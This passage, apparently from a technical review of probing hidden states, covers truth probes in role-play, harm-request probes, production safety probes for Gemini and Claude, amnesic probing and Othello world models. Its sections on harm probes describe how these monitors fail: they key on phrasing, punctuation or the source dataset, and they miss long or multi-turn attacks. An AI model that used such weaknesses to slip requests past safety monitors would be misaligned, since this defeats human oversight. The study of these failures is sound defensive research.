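A model playing Aristotle will assert that the sun goes round the earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether truth probes track what the character would believe or what is true. For 15 historical characters, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They trained the probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

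Prompting the model to play a character, or giving it biographical facts about one, changed its answers but barely changed how it represented truth. The table shows results for three kinds of further training on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the share of cases in which the model stood by a false claim after the user asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Claims defended |
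|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer process meant to instil a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| On harmful advice that makes the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, not a character's beliefs, so the comparison is loose. Because training can rotate the truth direction, Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe for each of these models. For the first kind of training, the probe's results match the model's behaviour, since the model mostly abandoned the character's false claims when challenged. Across individual statements, though, the probe's score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the claim.

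The apparent conflict between these results and Jayabahu's, where a probe followed the expected answer, may arise because the researchers probed different positions. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the last token of a statement in the user's turn, before the model has to respond. Jayabahu probed the position where the model must choose its answer, and the ally-trained probes ranked the rival trials correctly at earlier layers.

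The probe's scores also suggest that it responds to something besides truth. After the model was trained on answers in character, false claims that the character would have believed scored 0.43 on average, nearly halfway to true. Training had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they averaged about 0.38 before it. A claim such as the one about the aether sounds plausible and appears in many old books. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track coherence or likelihood. However, they also found that the truth direction was almost at right angles to the direction separating the two kinds of false statement, which is evidence against the probe simply detecting what the character would say.

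Even the format around a statement can affect how well a probe works. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on plain text and tested them on similar statements, with the same form, placed in a chat. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.92 at layer 56, but at layers 24 to 30 the probes did no better than guessing.

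## Do probes for harmful requests detect harm or phrasing?

Whether a request is harmful depends on what would probably happen if the model complied, so harmful requests have no fixed wording. But researchers who train probes for harm often take the harmful requests from one collection and the harmless ones from another. The two collections differ in much more than harm, and a probe can use any of these differences to separate them.

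### Nearly perfect until the dataset changes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful requests can go badly wrong. They combined one malicious dataset with one benign dataset, using up to 500 requests from each, and took the last layer's hidden state at the last token of every request. They then trained a support vector machine on 80% of these vectors. This type of classifier places the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples of either. Its accuracy on the other 20% was above 98% for every model and pair of datasets.

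They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new datasets were Dolly, which contains harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful ones. The table gives accuracy in %.

| Model | Malicious training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
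|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

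Every request in a new dataset has the same correct label, so accuracy here is the share of requests given that label. With ForbiddenQuestions as its malicious training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama labelled 99.6% of AdvBench requests harmless. A program that labels everything harmless would have done about as well on HarmBench and AdvBench, and better on Dolly.

The probes may have relied on a very simple cue. Probes on the first layer's hidden state at the last token reached 94 to 98% accuracy on familiar data, although the model has done hardly any processing by that layer. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that AdvBench requests always end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so the final punctuation mark alone separates the two almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues used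 BeaverTailsEval instead of AdvBench to compare the layers, but a similar difference in how the requests end could explain their result.

### Word counts, substitutions and paraphrases

Wang and colleagues ran three tests to find out what the probes had learned. They began with a baseline that never sees a hidden state. Naive Bayes counts how often each word $w$ occurs in the malicious and the benign training texts, and scores a new text with word counts $c_w$ by

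$$\sum_w c_w\,\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{malicious})}{P(w\mid\text{benign})}+\text{constant}$$

A word ten times as common in the malicious texts adds $\log 10\approx2.3$ to the score each time it occurs. The score is a weighted sum of word counts, so the method is one of the weak readers described earlier. Wang and colleagues also tried it on pairs and triples of adjacent words. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

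This shows that a score of 99% on these datasets is no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary, though it doesn't prove that the probes use the same words.

For the next test, they had GPT-4o keep the phrasing of each malicious request but replace the harmful words with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". This is the half of the two-way test in which the label should flip. They had trained the probes on the original malicious requests and on Alpaca or Dolly, and accuracy on the altered requests was between 8 and 37%.

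The altered requests are harmless, so 8% accuracy means that the probe still labelled 92% of them malicious. One caption in the paper describes the accuracy on them as high, but the rest of the paper makes sense only if "harmless" is the correct label. The probes evidently responded more to the phrase "How to make a" than to the mention of a bomb.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless altered requests, which changed the phrasing as well. With Alpaca as the benign training set, the accuracy was (in %):

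| Model | AdvBench, words replaced | AdvBench, also paraphrased | HarmBench, words replaced | HarmBench, also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.4 | 82.7 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.0 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4 | 99.8 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Both versions are harmless, so the change in phrasing must have caused the probes to change their labels. But the recovery doesn't mean that the probes became better at recognizing harmless requests, because in the earlier results they labeled most unfamiliar requests harmless, including harmful ones. To separate these two explanations, Wang and colleagues would have needed to paraphrase the original harmful requests too.

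The remaining test used the harmless part of XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes labelled 40 to 80% of these questions malicious. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words like "kill", which is plausible, but the phrase "How to" could also be responsible. Changing only "kill" to "stop" would separate the two explanations.

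The choice of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also scored 99% on familiar data but only about 23 to 30% on the altered requests.

### Is the information missing or unused?

Three explanations fit these failures. The hidden states may contain no usable information about harm. They may contain it, but the probe could fit the training data without using it. Or the probe may have learned which dataset a text came from, since sorting the training texts by dataset gives the same labels as sorting them by harm.

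The probes could fail in this way even if harm were easy to read, as a small example shows. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state reflects phrasing and the second reflects harm, with the malicious training requests at $(3,1)$ and the benign ones at $(-3,-1)$. The support vector machine puts its boundary halfway between them, which gives the weights $(3,1)$ and the constant 0. The table shows its output for four kinds of request.

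| Request | Vector | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar malicious phrasing | $(3,1)$ | 10 | malicious |
| Harmful words replaced, same phrasing | $(3,-1)$ | 8 | malicious (wrong) |
| Harmful, phrased like the benign data | $(-3,1)$ | −8 | harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless, phrased like the benign data | $(-3,-1)$ | −10 | harmless |

The weights $(0,1)$ would label all four kinds of request correctly, and the same training method would produce them if the training data included all four. When the data includes only the first and last rows, either harm or phrasing can separate the groups, and phrasing does so by a wider margin.

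The example also shows that a probe's measured performance depends on the metric. In the first row, the harmful request scores 10 and its harmless counterpart 8, so the probe ranks them correctly even though it labels both "malicious". On such pairs, the probe would have perfect AUC but zero accuracy on the altered requests. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can't distinguish a probe that is insensitive to harm from one whose threshold is in the wrong place.

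They also plotted the hidden states along the directions in which the states vary most, and found that the original and altered requests lay close together. Like the distances between sentence vectors, this closeness is only weak evidence that a linear probe couldn't tell the two apart.

Their best evidence that the models recognize harm is that Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B could usually tell whether a request was harmful when asked directly. They answered correctly for 96.5 to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench and for at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. Nobody had trained the models to separate these pairs of datasets, so their answers can't depend on the accidental differences that the probes learned.

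That makes it unlikely that the models lack the knowledge, but Wang and colleagues asked only about the original requests, and a model that merely reacted to alarming words could have done well on those. The question might also make the model compute something it otherwise wouldn't, in which case the hidden states that the probes read might not contain it.

Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi partly fill both gaps in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*. They built difference-of-means probes at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The harmful requests came from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca. On data like this, the AUC was very high almost from the start of training. The network had learned next to nothing by then, so the high AUC must have come from the words themselves.

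They then used the altered datasets from Wang and colleagues. The task was to rank original AdvBench and HarmBench requests above versions with the harmful words replaced. The untrained network now scored near chance, and the AUC rose more or less steadily with training. So the finished model's hidden states contain information that separates "bomb" from "bread" in the same sentence, even when the model isn't asked about harm. When the harmless requests were also paraphrased, scores were high again early in training, because sentence structure again distinguished them from the harmful ones.

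*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* also tests the paraphrases that Wang and colleagues left out. The researchers had a language model reword their test requests using different vocabulary but keeping the meaning. Early in training, this lowered the AUC in some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the AUC was high again in the finished model. For violence and privacy violations, it stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewording can't have removed every clue in the wording.

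These results suggest that the hidden states contain information about harm. The probe may have relied on phrasing because phrasing was the easier clue to the labels in its training data.

### Recognizing the dataset

Some of a probe's success may come from recognizing which dataset a prompt belongs to. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of harmful requests and several kinds of attack on AI systems, with 105,000 prompts in total, about half of them malicious. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of them also gives the label.

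Fomin compared two ways of testing a linear probe. In ordinary cross-validation, some prompts from every dataset are in the training data and others are in the test data. The stricter method trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Model | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
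| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A linear classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using the same hidden states, and with 97% accuracy using the features of a sparse autoencoder. Any probe could therefore use information about a prompt's source dataset.

This shortcut doesn't explain the whole drop, though. The drop was just as clear in datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. An unseen dataset may also contain a kind of attack that the others lack, which even a probe for real harm could miss. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points instead of rising. It rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions for dataset and harm seem to overlap, so removing one damages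 the other. Six other standard remedies didn't eliminate the drop either.

The variety of the training data helped. With Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe labelled 90.8% of the unseen AdvBench requests malicious, compared with 15 to 42% for the probes of Wang and colleagues on the same model. For HarmBench, it labelled 42.8% malicious, compared with 8 to 29%. The two studies also differ in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Fomin's probe is still a poor detector, since it missed more than half of the HarmBench requests. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify such text, found 97.4% of the harmful requests in the two datasets combined, while the probe found about 70%.

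*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes two probes, one of which was better at telling datasets apart than at detecting harm. That probe separated harmful from harmless requests in the same benchmark with an AUC of only 0.643, but it separated two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.866. The other probe, on a middle layer, detected harm much better (0.933), though it could also distinguish the harmless collections (0.792). With its threshold set to flag 1% of a general collection of instructions, this probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

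A simple check for any harm probe is to run it on two collections that contain no harmful requests. If its scores differ greatly between them, the probe is responding to something other than harm.

### Evidence for more than phrasing

Llorente-Saguer reached a much more favourable conclusion on largely the same datasets. After removing final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer trained linear probes on only 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, in 12 small models. The probes averaged an AUC of 0.982 on test data that included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, none of which was used in training.

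This result conflicts with Wang and colleagues less than it seems to. AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is. The probes also took the highest value of each vector entry across all tokens instead of reading only the last token, and they were trained on AdvBench, whose requests may be more like HarmBench's than ForbiddenQuestions' are. The test data included held-out requests from AdvBench and Alpaca. It didn't include pairs like "bomb" and "bread", so shared vocabulary could explain part of the score, though XSTest makes that less likely because its harmless questions also contain alarming words.

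Despite this AUC, the probes detected only about 80% of harmful requests when Llorente-Saguer allowed false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. The probes' directions also depended on how the vector was extracted. In the same layer, the directions from probes on the highest values and probes on the last token of the prompt were about 73 degrees apart.

A probe may detect harm or refusal depending on which token it reads. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined the unusual cases in which a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. These two labels nearly always agree in ordinary data, so a probe at the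 end of the prompt could learn to predict refusal and appear to detect harm.

Claims that meaning is "linearly separable" in hidden states need similar care. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that texts on six scientific topics separate linearly in 11 models, increasingly so in deeper layers. But texts on different topics also use different words, so the separation may reflect vocabulary rather than meaning. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that information about safety is linearly separable in Llama-3.1-8B, based on probes with 12.6 million parameters. A linear probe on one of that model's hidden states needs only about four thousand, so the success of these much larger probes doesn't show that the information is linearly separable.

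A better test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for a different label, the capabilities a model would need to handle a query. On 220 deliberately misleading queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified the feature in question correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short runs of words or on sentence embeddings. The probes must have used something those baselines couldn't get from the text, though they still made many errors.

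### Probes trained on varied data

People who build probes for practical use have tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader label than harm, which is whether a conversation could lead to serious real-world consequences. Even an innocent request for medical advice can count.

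GPT-4o wrote the training examples for both classes. In the first attempt, particular words revealed the label, so GPT-4o was then prompted to invent varied situations first and write requests for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. To remove the easiest remaining clues, examples were discarded if a classifier using only word counts could label them from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

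The probes read a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. On six existing datasets unlike the training data, including medical records and conversations about mental health, the best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. Probes that read only the last token, as in Wang and colleagues' study, did consistently worse than those that combined all the tokens. The results improved further after adding as few as 32 examples from the kind of data the probe would run on.

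GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may have learned its particular idea of high stakes, though human labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's. The probes still depended somewhat on single words. The best probe labelled a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not the same question without "emergency".

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model tested found 55%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them, along with 999 that are not. That is far too many errors to justify blocking users, but acceptable if a classifier that uses more compute then checks the flagged conversations.

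Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their training data included harmless look-alikes written or labelled by experts, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. These correspond to the second row of the four-vector example and prevent the probe from succeeding by recognizing the topic of security. All the test sets differed from the training data in some way. The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

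| Errors (%) | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, harmless security requests | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, very long inputs | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks, conversations of several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |

On harmless security requests, the linear probe's false alarm rate was far below the 40 to 80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones helps. The linear probe fails on very long inputs because it averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short request hardly affects the result. This failure has little to do with meaning. The selected probe instead takes the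 highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it handled long inputs well after training only on short ones.

The selected probe also passes each hidden state through a small neural network before scoring it. This suits monitoring, but it makes the probe's accuracy weaker evidence about what Gemini represents.

Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has done something similar with Claude. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, including the model's reply, and passes suspicious ones to a stronger stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional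 Classifiers* it adds only about 1% more computation. The system therefore rarely interrupts ordinary users, but because the rate covers both stages, we can't tell from it how often the linear probe alone mistakes phrasing for harm. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate language model work better together than either does alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

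## Does the model use the meaning that a probe finds?

Reassigning the meanings of a robot's instructions can show that training shaped a model's vectors to suit the original meanings, but not that the model uses what a probe recovers from those vectors. In the boxes task, for example, a probe at the box number detected very accurately whether an object had left that box, yet erasing this information did not change the model's answers.

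### Labels that the task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge entailment on data that made certain grammatical properties useless for the task. For tense, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help predict entailment. They trained other networks on an equally large sample of the original data, then probed both sets of networks for tense using new sentences in the past and present. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one design, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing would give 50%.

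| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe's test sentences used different target words from its training sentences, so it can't have memorized a tag for each word. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, but it was again almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

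In a second experiment, the networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random as noise, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Shrinking the network's hidden state made the "c" harder to detect without making the network worse at its task. A small memory may therefore contain less incidental information, so a successful probe on a compressed memory may be slightly better evidence that the model uses what the probe finds.

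### Erase the label and measure the damage

If a model uses a label, removing it should damage the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method. They train a linear probe with weights $W$, then remove from every hidden state $h$ the part that the probe can detect:

$$h'=Ph,\qquad P=I-W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}W,\qquad WPh=0$$

This form of $P$ assumes that no row of $W$ is a weighted sum of the others. With a single row, the formula amounts to the subtraction that Acevedo and colleagues used to remove a centroid. Applying $P$ makes the probe's weighted sums 0 for every hidden state. A new probe may still find the label along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.

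Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still output the right word at each position. The input included these words, so BERT was right 94% of the time before the change. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Erased label | Probe accuracy before (%) | Directions removed | Right words after erasing (%) | Right words after random removal (%) |
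|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech clearly matters for the output. The starts and ends of phrases don't matter for it, although a probe recovers them far better than the 59% accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The result for grammatical links is hard to interpret, because BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random does nearly as much damage as removing the information about links.

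If erasing a label from one layer doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the label. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers did reduce its accuracy at guessing hidden words, so the model may use them there and no longer need them at the end. Later layers can also rebuild a label. Erasing part of speech from one of the first seven layers made probes on later layers only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual.

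A drop in accuracy after erasure can also mislead, because the erased directions may contain information about other properties. To check for this, the researchers supplied the correct label separately and retrained the output step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical links, so erasing grammatical links had removed more than the label.

### Do better grammar probes go with better grammar?

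*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models make fewer grammatical errors when linear probes can recover sentence structure from them more accurately. The study compared 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested their grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

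None of the three kinds of dependency probe significantly predicted the models' overall scores, and the best explained about 5% of the variation. Probe results were significantly linked to scores on only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. That link may be a coincidence, because a control probe unrelated to grammar, trained to recover distances between fixed word vectors, also predicted scores on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

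Most of the models' overall scores fell between 78 and 86%, and such small differences make any relationship hard to detect. But Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences from four difficult parts of the test, where scores varied much more. They checked whether the probe found the link that decides the answer, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four parts, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60% of sentences for most models. Agreement would be about the same if the probe's successes were unrelated to the model's. For example, if a probe is right 60% of the time and a model 70%, they agree by chance on $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=54\%$ of sentences.

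These results show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. They don't show that the models don't use sentence structure, since nobody edited the vectors to test this. The models may also represent structure in a form other than the trees linguists draw, in which case the probes were trained on the wrong label, as happened in the best-known study of a board game.

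### A board that the text never describes

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc captures any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour, and the captured discs change colour. Every move must capture at least one disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", and it predicts the next one. The latent state is the board. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, much as a paraphrase describes the same situation, and changing one move can alter many squares. Whether a square has a disc depends only on whether its name has occurred, but the disc's colour depends on all the captures since.

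The trained model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained one. Li and colleagues then left all games with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the total, out of training. The error rate on those games, which the model can't have memorized, was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across the layers.

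| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe did poorly on the untrained network, so its extra capacity alone doesn't explain its success on the trained one. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

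To test whether the model uses this representation, they changed the hidden state $x$ at the last move until the probe's output matched a board $B'$ that differed in one square:

$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ measures how far the probe's output $p(x)$ is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They repeated the change in successive layers because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. To count errors, they compared the $N$ legal moves on $B'$ with the model's $N$ most probable moves, counting both illegal moves among the model's $N$ and legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

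### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On the same model, the lowest error rates were:

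| Probe | Labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for a linear probe with the new labels, rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5%.

The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour is then

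$$c=m\,t$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. If a hidden state contains $m$ and $t$ as separate entries, black discs are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and white discs are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. These are the four points from the first section, which a small non-linear probe can handle but a linear one can't.

This also explains the linear probe's score on the original labels. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about $53+47/2\approx76\%$ of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

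With the new labels, it was enough to add the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden state in each layer, which is a much simpler edit. The table gives the average number of errors in the model's predicted moves.

| Edit | Changing a disc's owner | Emptying a square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Adjust $x$ using the non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Add the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

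A linear probe's failure may therefore mean that the experimenter described the situation differently from the model. Nanda and colleagues call this "the danger of projecting our preconceptions". Their example is a network that computes gravity. The formula for gravity uses squared distance, so the network might have a neuron that equals squared distance. It would then represent squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly. The same problem can affect stories. In the study of two characters and their drinks, the hidden state contained "the first drink" in some layers, so a linear probe for the drink's name could fail there while a probe for its position succeeded.

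An experimenter who tries enough ways of labelling the data may find one that works by chance. In Othello, other evidence supports the new labels. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, and edits based on these labels work very well. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

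### Does the model always need the board?

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board. This suggests that the model doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't require the whole board. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model evidently still uses the board then, perhaps alongside other methods.

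Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested instead whether a model that predicts well will rely on the underlying state when it learns something new. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a small set of games with these labels. They repeated this with many random labellings $D$ and compared the model's outputs $\hat m_D$ for pairs of new games $x$ and $x'$. With $\phi(x)$ for the board that results from $x$, the two measures are

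$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big)$$

IB stands for inductive bias, the kind of rule that a learner tends to pick up from limited data. R-IB is high if the model treats games that lead to the same board alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes games that lead to different boards. Both depend only on whether two boards are the same, so they don't change if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". In the reported scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

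| Model | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not trained on Othello first | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, not trained on Othello first | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello first | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the board itself, the predicted board often had some wrong squares but still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

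This result is compatible with the linear probe's 99.6% accuracy because the two tests measure different things. A probe can pick out just the information in the vector about the square in question. Fine-tuning changes the model and can use anything in its vectors, including which moves are legal. A model could therefore fail this test even if a probe can read every square. The failure still has practical consequences, since models with better scores also did better when the researchers fine-tuned them on new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs.

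They also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities. Kepler could also predict orbits from their shapes without knowing about forces, so accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has learned the state that produced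 the data.

### What can an edit establish?

When an edit changes the output as predicted, the edited vector must influence the output, but it is less certain that the model produces the same output in the same way without the edit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared edited vectors with natural ones for three common editing methods. All three methods pushed vectors away from those the model normally computes. Even copying part of one natural vector into another can do this. For example, if natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, copying the second entry of $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle. The edit to the beaker descriptions likewise combined vectors from two texts in a way that no actual text had produced.

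Vectors outside the normal range can activate parts of a network that are otherwise silent. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which a hidden state $h$ with four entries feeds into three units:

$$u_1=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
$$u_2=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5)$$
$$u_3=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the two averages, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes use this kind of direction.

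| Hidden state | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
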